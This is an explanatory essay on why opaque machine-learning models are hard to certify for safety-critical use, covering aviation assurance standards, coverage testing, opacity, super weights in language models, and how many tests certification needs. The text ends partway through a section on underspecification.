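# Why opaque machine-learning models are hard to assure, and what measuring accuracy, robustness and predictability can establish

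## What assurance requires and how machine learning differs

Machine learning makes software from examples. Engineers collect cases with the right answers, and a procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs match those answers closely enough. The finished program is called a model. Hospitals run models on medical scans, carmakers use them to detect pedestrians, and aircraft makers are studying them for tasks like finding a runway in a camera image. A mistake in any of these tasks can kill people, so somebody has to judge the equipment safe before it is used. The methods for judging safety were developed for software that people write line by line.

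Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence for a system is sufficient. A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "sound the alarm within one second" rather than "be safe". Traceability is a documented link from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that checks it.

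Assurance also requires a safety argument, a structured case that links a claim of safety to the evidence and assumptions behind it and explains why the evidence is good enough. According to a report from the Californian research institute SRI, standards mostly specify the evidence and leave the argument unwritten. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the missing argument for DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software. They found that this argument depends heavily on a separate safety process and on system requirements that come from outside the software team. DO-178C therefore gives confidence that code meets its requirements, but it gives much less when nobody can write those requirements down.

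### One failure in a billion hours

How much confidence is enough depends on how bad the outcome would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades "failure conditions", meaning the effects of failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a major failure condition may occur on average about once in 100,000 flight hours at most, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a catastrophic one, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, once in a billion. In other words, nobody should expect a given catastrophic failure condition even once in the combined lives of all aircraft of a type. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure seems.

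The figure comes from fairly rough arithmetic. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, starts from the 1970s, when aviation had about four accidents per million hours and people attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. Regulators set a goal of less than one such accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident and divides the allowance equally among them, so that each gets one per billion hours.

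General industry has a similar limit on dangerous failures. The standard IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of programmable equipment into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 4, the strictest, means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), railways use the same scale, and their software standard recognises artificial intelligence only at SIL 0, which is below the four levels.

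A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours, so no test campaign will demonstrate the figure directly. For hardware, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of independent parts. Software faults are mistakes present in the program from the first day, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that the statistics used for physical devices don't apply to them. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The billion-hour target still applies to the aircraft, but for the software a disciplined process replaces a measured failure rate.

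### How hand-written software earns approval

DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, and level E has no objectives. The logic described below applies to the upper levels. Hayhurst and colleagues set it out for the previous edition, and the current edition keeps it.

In a much simplified example, the system requirement for a ground-proximity warning is that the crew be warned when the aircraft is about to descend into terrain. Engineers refine this into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. One low-level requirement is to sound the alarm if the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground, is descending faster than 1,500 feet a minute, and has its landing gear up. A programmer implements that in a line or two of code. A reviewer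 can trace each line of code to a low-level requirement and each low-level requirement to a high-level one, or follow the same links from the requirements down to the code.

Goodloe defines correctness formally in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the required result. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Goodloe calls φ an actionable specification if engineers can check it. The alarm rule is one, and it defines wrong behaviour as anything that breaks it.

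Testers then write tests from the requirements, without using the code to determine the expected results, and show that every requirement is tested. These tests can miss code that no requirement mentions, such as a branch that a developer added to mute the alarm on the test bench and then forgot. To find such code, engineers measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. They must explain why any remaining code didn't run. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

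Coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. Statement coverage, which applies at levels A to C, requires every statement to run at least once. This is a weak check, because a single test in which all three alarm conditions hold would run the alarm line and would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage, for levels A and B, requires each decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which tests must show that each condition by itself can change the outcome. For the alarm, that takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, then one with each condition false in turn. In general, a decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests, while testing every combination would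 take about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

Tests show that the required functions are present, and coverage shows that no code has gone untested. Together they make unintended behaviour unlikely.

### How training works

Now suppose the job is to spot other aircraft in images from a forward camera. Nobody knows how to write a rule for this in terms of pixels, so engineers train a model. The common method for safety-related work is supervised learning, which works roughly as follows.

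Engineers gather images and label each one "aircraft" or "no aircraft". They choose a form for the model, usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The stored numbers, called parameters, start at more or less arbitrary values, and there may be millions of them. The network takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the image shows an aircraft (label 1) and the score is 0.2, the error, measured for example as the squared difference, is 0.64. The training program works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If this raises the score to 0.25, the error falls to about 0.56. The program repeats this over all the images many times.

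The model is a function h_θ with parameters θ. Engineers train it on examples (xᵢ, uᵢ), each pairing an input with its correct answer. To find a θ that makes the average error L(θ) over these examples small, they repeat the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. They then freeze the parameters and run the model on a test set of examples held out from training to estimate how often it will be right on new images.

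Delseny and colleagues distinguish three ways the trained model can miss the ideal function. The chosen form of model may contain no function close enough to the ideal. The examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not fit the world best. And the adjustment procedure may stop at a θ that isn't the best fit to the examples. None of these is a coding mistake, so the model can be wrong about a grey aircraft against grey cloud even when every line of the training program is correct.

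### Where each check loses its object

An image model's top-level requirement can look like any other system's. "Detect any aircraft within two miles, in daylight" is a reasonable requirement, and people can check each case by looking at the picture. The difficulty begins when developers try to refine it into more detailed requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of runways. No text or conventional model can describe how a runway appears under every variation in light, weather and sensor behavior, so developers supply millions of images and hope these cover what the description leaves out. Goodloe similarly asks what could specify a hummingbird, other than a collection of hummingbird photographs.

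Without low-level requirements, reviewers have nothing to trace a model's parameters to. They can trace the code for multiplication and addition to a requirement for those operations, but the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, and no document records why parameter number 4,817,203 is 0.031. People can't simply find the reason by inspecting the network either, which is the problem of opacity.

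A neural network has no reasoned path from the requirement to the arithmetic it performs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper goes further and treats networks as failing to give the same output for the same input. That is mostly wrong for a frozen image model, which does the same arithmetic every time.

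One way around this is to declare the trained model itself to be the low-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) takes this approach, which allows reviews, analysis and ordinary requirements-based tests to meet many of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives. But test coverage of the requirements that the model expresses can't be achieved, because nobody can list them. This is probably why the paper aims at level D, where the standard requires neither low-level requirements coverage nor structural coverage.

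Structural coverage also fails, because tests can reach full coverage without checking what the network has learned. The code that runs a network is a short loop, and every image takes essentially the same path through it. A single randomly chosen input can therefore reach 100 percent code coverage, a result that both this paper and the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) repeat. Coverage would still be 100 percent if all the parameters were scrambled. Coverage can reveal a forgotten branch in the alarm code as a line that no test ran, but it can't reveal an unwanted behavior in the image model, such as a blind spot for white gliders, because no particular line of code produces it.

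MC/DC is no more useful for neural networks. A network whose units use a smooth function such as tanh has no decisions to cover, so the criterion is trivial to meet. With the popular ReLU function, which passes positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, each unit is a small decision, and a hundred units allow about 10³⁰ on-off patterns. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) calls full coverage of these patterns intractable.

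Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates. Goodloe considers it easy to achieve and not very meaningful, and experiments give that view some support. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment on a well-known image network, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. It tested whether sets with higher coverage, on a measure modelled on MC/DC, also contained more adversarial inputs, meaning images altered to make the network err. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them. The experiment covered only one network and a rather artificial kind of fault, but the 2019 survey describes experiments with natural images that found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed.

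Aircraft already fly with parts that nobody fully understands, so Delseny and colleagues looked among them for precedents for machine learning. Commercial processors are so complex that certifiers treat them partly as black boxes. But a processor has an exactly defined instruction set, and millions of copies have run for years in other products with a published list of known faults. A model trained for one task has no such definition or service history. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, are statistical and depend on data much as a trained model does. But they have few inputs and a physical model of the error, and a standard written for that one function specifies how to test them.

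The case for optimism is stronger for tasks that engineers could specify without machine learning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, began as a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and a neural network does the same job in three megabytes. Goodloe argues that because people know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, they can write actionable specifications for the network and test it against them. On this view, the difficulty comes more from perception and similar tasks than from neural networks themselves. That seems right, although perception is also where developers most want to use machine learning.

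### How engineers named the gap

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) were among the earlier engineers to describe the problem in terms of conventional development. Drawing on automated driving, they identified four things missing from machine-learning models: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness (correct output despite small disturbances of the input). They compared these gaps with an established software quality standard and found that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness were the most damaging. They regard the lack of a design specification as unavoidable, because the models' good performance comes from learning more parameters in training than engineers could specify by hand.

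The proposed remedy is to use data in place of documents, with test data as the requirements specification and training data as the indirect design specification. In the example given, the requirement specifies that 40 percent of cases are in fine daytime weather, 30 percent on fine nights, 20 percent on rainy days and 10 percent on rainy nights, and sets a performance target for each condition. In fine daytime weather, the model should recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles. These targets can be checked, which is a real gain, but they allow far more failures than one in a billion, and a model could meet them while missing every pedestrian in a wheelchair.

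Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper for a French working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the railway company SNCF and other organisations. It covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and lists seven challenges. Specifiability, explainability and robustness closely match Kuwajima's complaints. Data quality and representativeness is a challenge because data define the model's behaviour. Verifiability means being able to determine whether an implementation meets its requirements, and resilience means that the system can keep operating after a fault. The seventh challenge is probabilistic assessment. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often define key concepts in probability differently, so an error rate per image can't be compared directly with a limit on failures per flight hour.

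Four years later, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) described much the same gap. According to the report, an ordinary component has a written functional specification, while a learned one has a set of training examples. Those examples are always an incomplete specification because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the model behaving smoothly between them. Kuwajima and colleagues had put the requirement in the test data instead, which seems sounder because a model can reproduce its training examples perfectly and fail on everything else. For similar protection, the National Academies want developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set accuracy targets for each, and have a separate team collect the verification data.

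They conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because these components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Some of these assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, such as the assumption that the training data varies in every way that will matter later. The FAA and its European counterpart are still developing their guidance, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes the mismatch between data-driven development and the aviation standards as a central obstacle. It cites a review of certification approaches that concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

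## Opacity: why a model's parameters cannot be read as a design

Reviewers can't trace a model's parameters to its requirements, and people usually explain this by calling the model opaque. "Opaque" can refer to several different problems, some of which an authority can solve fairly easily.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three kinds of opacity in systems like spam filters and credit scoring. The first arises when companies or states keep an algorithm secret. The second arises because many people can't read code, so they may not understand even a public algorithm that affects them. The third is specific to machine learning, and Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

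An authority can deal with secrecy by refusing approval until the manufacturer hands over the files, and with a lack of expertise by hiring people who read code. But even reviewers who have every parameter and the necessary training can't tell which requirement a given parameter helps to meet. The remaining obstacle to assurance is therefore the mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason.

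Philosophers had found a similar problem in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts one needs to know to judge the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys regarded simulations as essentially opaque because nobody can examine every step, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends this point to neural networks with many layers. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is a matter of degree, because people can learn more about a process and some people know more than others.

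This definition is too broad to explain what blocks assurance. Probably nobody knows every relevant element of a large flight-control program either, but authorities can approve such programs because reviewers divide the work. Each piece of code has its own requirement, and a reviewer can judge one piece without knowing the inside of all the others. Humphreys comes closer to what assurance needs in an earlier remark, where he wanted a model to break down into steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with others".

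Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following the steps isn't enough. Humphreys had described computations as too fast for people to follow, but anyone can read a log after the program stops. A complete log might take longer than a lifetime to check, and a person who followed one input all the way through would still not know how the program treats other inputs. Creel therefore distinguishes three things a person might know:

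- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the input data.

A person can have one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but found coding errors only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would discover that by reading the code.

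Engineers can have run transparency for the aircraft detector because they can compute every unit's response from the image and the parameters. They can also read the code, and they know the algorithm that trained the model. But they lack functional transparency for the learned procedure that separates aircraft from clouds. Creel notes that tracing a network's units would not explain why it classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly calls neural networks "structurally transparent" although their workings elude understanding.

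### Is the number of parameters the problem?

Engineers often attribute a model's opacity to its size. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) describe models as nonlinear estimators with up to trillions of interacting parameters, too complex for people to understand without indirect methods. Worden (2026) goes further in *AI and World Models*, arguing that any theory of a large network would be an unstructured catalogue of billions of weights (the parameters that multiply a unit's inputs), so nobody, not even a future superintelligence, could ever construct a manageable one.

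Worden illustrates this with a program that multiplies integers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows only that the 120 entries tested are correct. But a reviewer can also read the table. A table for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, and an ordinary computer can check them all against known arithmetic in about a second. If the entry for 17 × 23 is 319 instead of 391, the reviewer will find the error and can correct it without changing any other product. The example therefore seems to count against the claim about size.

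In the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a neural network replaces a lookup table several hundred times its size. The network is harder to review despite being smaller, because a reviewer can look up the table's entry for a given encounter between two aircraft, while no part of the network corresponds to that encounter alone.

People can also read a large linear model piece by piece. It computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are inputs and the w's are weights. Each weight is the amount by which the score rises when its input rises by one, whatever the other inputs are. A reader can therefore state exactly what any weight does to the score, even in a model with a million inputs, which nobody could keep in mind as a whole. The weights can still mislead people about causes when two inputs usually rise and fall together.

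Having few parameters doesn't make a model readable either. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows that a smooth function with a single parameter, built from a few trigonometric and exponential functions, can fit any dataset to any precision, including images and sound. A cruder method is to store the answers one after another as the decimals of a single number, so that 250, 731 and 064 become 0.250731064. The first three decimals are the first answer. Multiplying by 1,000 and dropping the whole part makes the next answer the first three decimals.

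The trick works because a real number can have endlessly many digits, and so can hold unlimited information. Ordinary computer programs limit how many digits a number can have, so a working version would need an extraordinarily long number. A perfect fit to old data is also no reason to trust the model's output on new data. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the parameter count how much behaviour there was to check, because the single parameter would determine all of it.

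### One weight, several answers

In a neural network, each parameter affects many behaviours, each behaviour depends on many parameters, and the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of others. Even a network with seven parameters can have all three properties. By contrast, each entry in a table has a separate function, as does each weight in a linear model.

Suppose the network has to answer four unrelated yes-or-no questions. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, encode which question somebody is asking. The network has two ReLU units:

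h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is a score, *a*h₁ + *b*h₂, and a score above zero means yes. Suppose training ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = −3. The other five parameters are the four input weights, all equal to 1, and the −1 in the second unit. The table gives the scores for these values of *a* and *b* and for three altered versions.

| Question and correct answer | x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | *a* = 1, *b* = −3 | *a* = 0, *b* = −3 | *a* = 2, *b* = −3 | *a* = 2, *b* = −5 |
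|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a mammal? Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 2 | 2 |
| Is seven a prime number? Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 2 | 2 |
| Is Oslo in Sweden? No | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 (wrong) | −1 |
| Does lead float on water? No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting *a* to zero changes the answers about two unrelated subjects, whales and prime numbers, so nobody could label *a* "the whale weight". Raising *a* to 2 makes the answer about Oslo wrong, but also lowering *b* to −5 makes it right again, so whether *a* = 2 is a mistake depends on the value of *b*.

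This makes faults hard to locate. The version with *a* = 2 and *b* = −3 puts Oslo in Sweden. Engineers can repair it by lowering *a* to 1 or *b* to −5. Either change makes all four answers correct, so neither weight is the faulty one on its own. In the multiplication table, by contrast, the wrong entry was wrong whatever the other entries were.

Size makes a model harder to understand when its parameters interact. A patient reader can work out everything the small network does, because its seven parameters form only 21 pairs. Seven billion parameters form about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and parameters also interact in larger groups. If they didn't interact, a model of that size would be tedious to review, but reviewers could divide the work as they do for ordinary code.

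Nothing in the basic training method restricts each weight to one job. The network's units may not match any human category either. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes an earlier paper he co-wrote on representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". A reviewer might find exactly which images activate a unit and still have no word for what they have in common. Interpretability researchers have so far had partial success in recovering readable descriptions from trained networks.

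### Removing one weight from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied several of these models, including Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters. They found one weight in an early layer of Llama-7B that the model could not work without, and called it a super weight. At first, this looks like evidence that single parameters can be very informative.

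When they set that weight to zero, Llama-7B produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. On the test that asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a collection of Wikipedia text. When they instead kept the super weight and removed 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger, average accuracy fell only to 69.2 percent and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

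The researchers also worked out part of the mechanism. The super weight multiplies a number that is already large, producing an enormous value that passes through the later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model gives filler words higher probabilities. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the model without the weight gave its highest probability, 9.0 percent, to "the". When the researchers restored the enormous value but left the weight at zero, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

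Finding the super weight does little to help engineers trace faults to individual parameters. Removing it damaged every task at once, so it is an extreme case of one parameter serving many behaviours. Knowing where it is doesn't explain why the intact model gets a particular question wrong.

The weight's size was not a good guide to its importance either, since larger weights were dispensable. Yu and colleagues found the weight by running the model on a prompt and looking for sudden spikes in the numbers passing through the model. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

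In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removals in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing between one and six weights sharply raised perplexity in all five. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, it rose from 13 to almost 48,000. Multiple-choice accuracy was affected less consistently. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, probably because picking the most likely of four fixed answers is easier than writing text.

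Removing a couple of the largest weights from five further models had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the researchers chose the weights by size and didn't look for spikes. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, did look for spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. When Wesel zeroed the suspect weights, only one of the models tested, Qwen3-MoE, lost the ability to write coherent text.

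Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve the OLMo models by training only the weights they had identified as most important, between 100 and 8,192 at a time. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell to about 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent. That comparison comes from a single run, and the researchers selected most of the "important" weights by size, so only a few were super weights in the original sense. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the weights a model depends on most are the right place to repair it.

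Liu and colleagues (2025) studied which units in language models store facts of a given type. They found that each type of fact depends on many units, that different types share units, and that switching off the units for one type can affect others. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that people can remove 30 to 50 percent of the weights of large pretrained models, without retraining, before performance collapses. A reviewer who tested weights one at a time would therefore find many that seem to have no effect, and perhaps a few on which the whole model seems to depend.

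Researchers have since traced more of the mechanism around super weights. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) studies the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first word of a text. It examines a few "super neurons" in Llama-2, including number 7890, which feeds the super weight in the seven-billion-parameter version. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the enormous values to the weights of one layer. This is progress in reading a network, but it explains something the model does with every text, whereas a safety engineer usually needs to explain a failure on one kind of input.

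### What full access to the parameters allows

The parameters are still useful to an authority. Anyone who has them can copy the model exactly. Engineers can also compare the file installed in an aircraft with the approved file, number by number, to be sure that the model in service is the one they tested. This check matters because one corrupted number in seven billion can ruin a model, as the super-weight experiments show.

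Full access also lets people compute any single output exactly. After an accident, investigators who have the stored camera image can run the frozen model on it again, inspect the value of every unit, and establish whether the model or a hardware fault produced the output. They can then brighten the image or remove a cloud and see whether the output changes. For an exact match, they need the same software and hardware, because different machines can round numbers differently. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, they also need a record of the random choices.

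Designers who can watch every step of a model's training may still not understand how its weights developed. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish this problem from not knowing which real-world patterns the model has encoded. They attribute it to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. They think some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would fundamentally change how the models learn. A complete training log would record every change to a parameter and the calculation that caused it, but it would not link the parameter to a requirement.

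Finally, people can prove things about a network whose parameters they have. Worden denies this, arguing that no deduction can establish a general property across a set of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. The seven-parameter network is a counterexample. If each input for the whale question is off by at most 0.1, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −3, the score equals s up to s = 1, and above that it equals s − 3(s − 1), or 3 − 2s. The lowest score in the whole range is 0.6, so the answer is always yes. This proves the answer for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

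Proofs get much harder as networks grow, and Worden's claim would be easier to defend if it were about difficulty. Vidot and colleagues report that engineers already use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to verify well-defined properties of learned models. Such a proof needs a precise statement of the property. Engineers can state in numbers that a score must stay above zero when each input changes by at most 0.1, but they can't yet do the same for "detect any aircraft within two miles".

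## Why many different models pass the same tests

Reviewers can test a trained network's outputs even if nobody can tell how it works by inspecting it. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a flexible type of model can give the right output for every tested input and almost any output for the rest. The number of tests needed depends on what other models training could have produced.

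### Ruling out every rival

The ground-proximity alarm should sound when three conditions all hold. Suppose a tester can't see the code but knows that the program checks no conditions other than these three, and sounds the alarm when all the conditions it checks hold. The only possible mistake is to leave out a condition, and three tests, each with a different condition false and the other two true, are enough to find any omission. For example, a program that doesn't check the landing gear will wrongly sound the alarm in the test where the gear is down.

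Now suppose the program could be any of the 256 functions of three yes-or-no inputs. For each of the eight combinations of inputs, one of these functions is wrong only on that combination, so the tester needs all eight tests. The program may be the same in both cases, and only the range of alternatives has changed.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) makes this precise. Let H be the class of functions that a given kind of model can compute, and let f* be the function the model should compute. A set of labelled examples is a certificate for f* if every function in H that gets those examples right also equals f* on all other inputs. This kind of certificate has nothing to do with an authority's approval. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest certificate for f*. For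 the alarm, it is 3 in the narrow class and 8 in the wide one.

The proof that a certificate must be large works by constructing many rivals to f*. Suppose the inputs are strings of *n* bits, and we group them by the values of *t* chosen bits. This gives 2ᵗ blocks, and every input belongs to exactly one of them. For each block there is a rival that equals f* outside the block and gives the same answer, yes or no, to every input inside it. The rival uses whichever answer is wrong on at least half of the block, so it must differ from f*.

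An example eliminates a rival only if the rival gets it wrong, and each rival is wrong only inside its own block. The blocks don't overlap, so each example eliminates at most one rival. Fewer than 2ᵗ examples therefore fail to eliminate at least one rival, so the certificate size is at least 2ᵗ. With *t* = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion examples, which would take roughly 350 years to test at 100 per second.

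The proof works only if H contains all those rivals, and a little extra capacity is enough to include them. A threshold circuit, for example, is a network of gates that each add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If a circuit for f* has at least two layers, one extra gate can detect a pattern and override the circuit's normal answer through a connection to the output gate with a large enough weight. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the gate checks whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, which is true for that pattern alone. Outside the block, the new gate outputs 0 and changes nothing. So if f* needs at most *s* gates and the class allows *s* + 1, every certificate needs at least 2ᵗ examples, for any *t* up to *n*.

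They proved the same for an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer's attention heads score the positions in the input and pass on information from those with the highest scores. One extra head in the last layer and six extra numbers stored at each position are enough. Four of the numbers encode whether a position matches the pattern, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Contradictions get the highest score, so the head signals a match only when there are none. The other two numbers carry that signal to the output.

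Some functions in the smaller classes have short certificates. One can be found by starting with the whole class H, picking an input on which the functions disagree, keeping the smaller group of functions that give the same output, and repeating until one function is left. Each step at least halves the number of functions, so this takes at most log₂|H| steps (rounded up). The inputs picked are the remaining function's certificate. Adding a single gate to the class can make the certificate for that same function exponentially long.

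The theorem is much less alarming if a fixed error rate is acceptable. For a rate of one wrong input in a million, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. With 100-bit inputs, that rate still permits about 10²⁴ wrong inputs, but safety depends on how often they occur in use. The theorem also applies only to testing. An engineer who could read a small circuit would probably notice a gate wired to override the output.

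### Networks that learned to check addition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such rivals among models produced by ordinary training. They trained small transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, to check whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was right. During training, the models also received the correct intermediate results, including the carries.

A model passed only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. Each pair came with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit flipped, so each check contained 280,000 examples for 12-bit numbers. For each number length, the researchers then tested 150 passing models on pairs kept out of training.

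| Length of the numbers | Examples in the held-out test | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty 10-bit models had no errors in common, much like the rivals in the proof. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but only someone who already knew where the errors were could choose those examples. A tester picking at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples for a 95 percent chance of catching all ten models, mainly because one model made only a single error. Of the 44 faulty 12-bit models, 40 had no errors in common with one another.

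These models were still very accurate. The median faulty 12-bit model made about one error in four million examples, and 106 of the 150 models made none. The errors also followed a pattern that a good tester might guess. For 10-bit numbers, 65 of the 72 known errors were in the third of the test set where the proposed sum was either correct or wrong in one of its top three bits. But one faulty 12-bit model had no errors of that kind.

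### Which rivals training produces

The theorem shows that rival models exist in the class, but training may never produce most of them. Gradual adjustment of parameters seems unlikely to build a detector for one 40-bit pattern, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier. There is some evidence that training favours simple functions. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Requential Coding* that larger language models compress into fewer bits than smaller ones with the same performance, despite having more parameters. Assurance therefore depends on whether the models that training does produce differ in important ways.

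D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This causes problems when those models behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard two-parameter model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that rate. It is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected at once in the first version and less than 5 percent in the second.

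For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained copy, varying only the starting point and random seed of the final training stage. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some used damaged versions of the standard test images, and one used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

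| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
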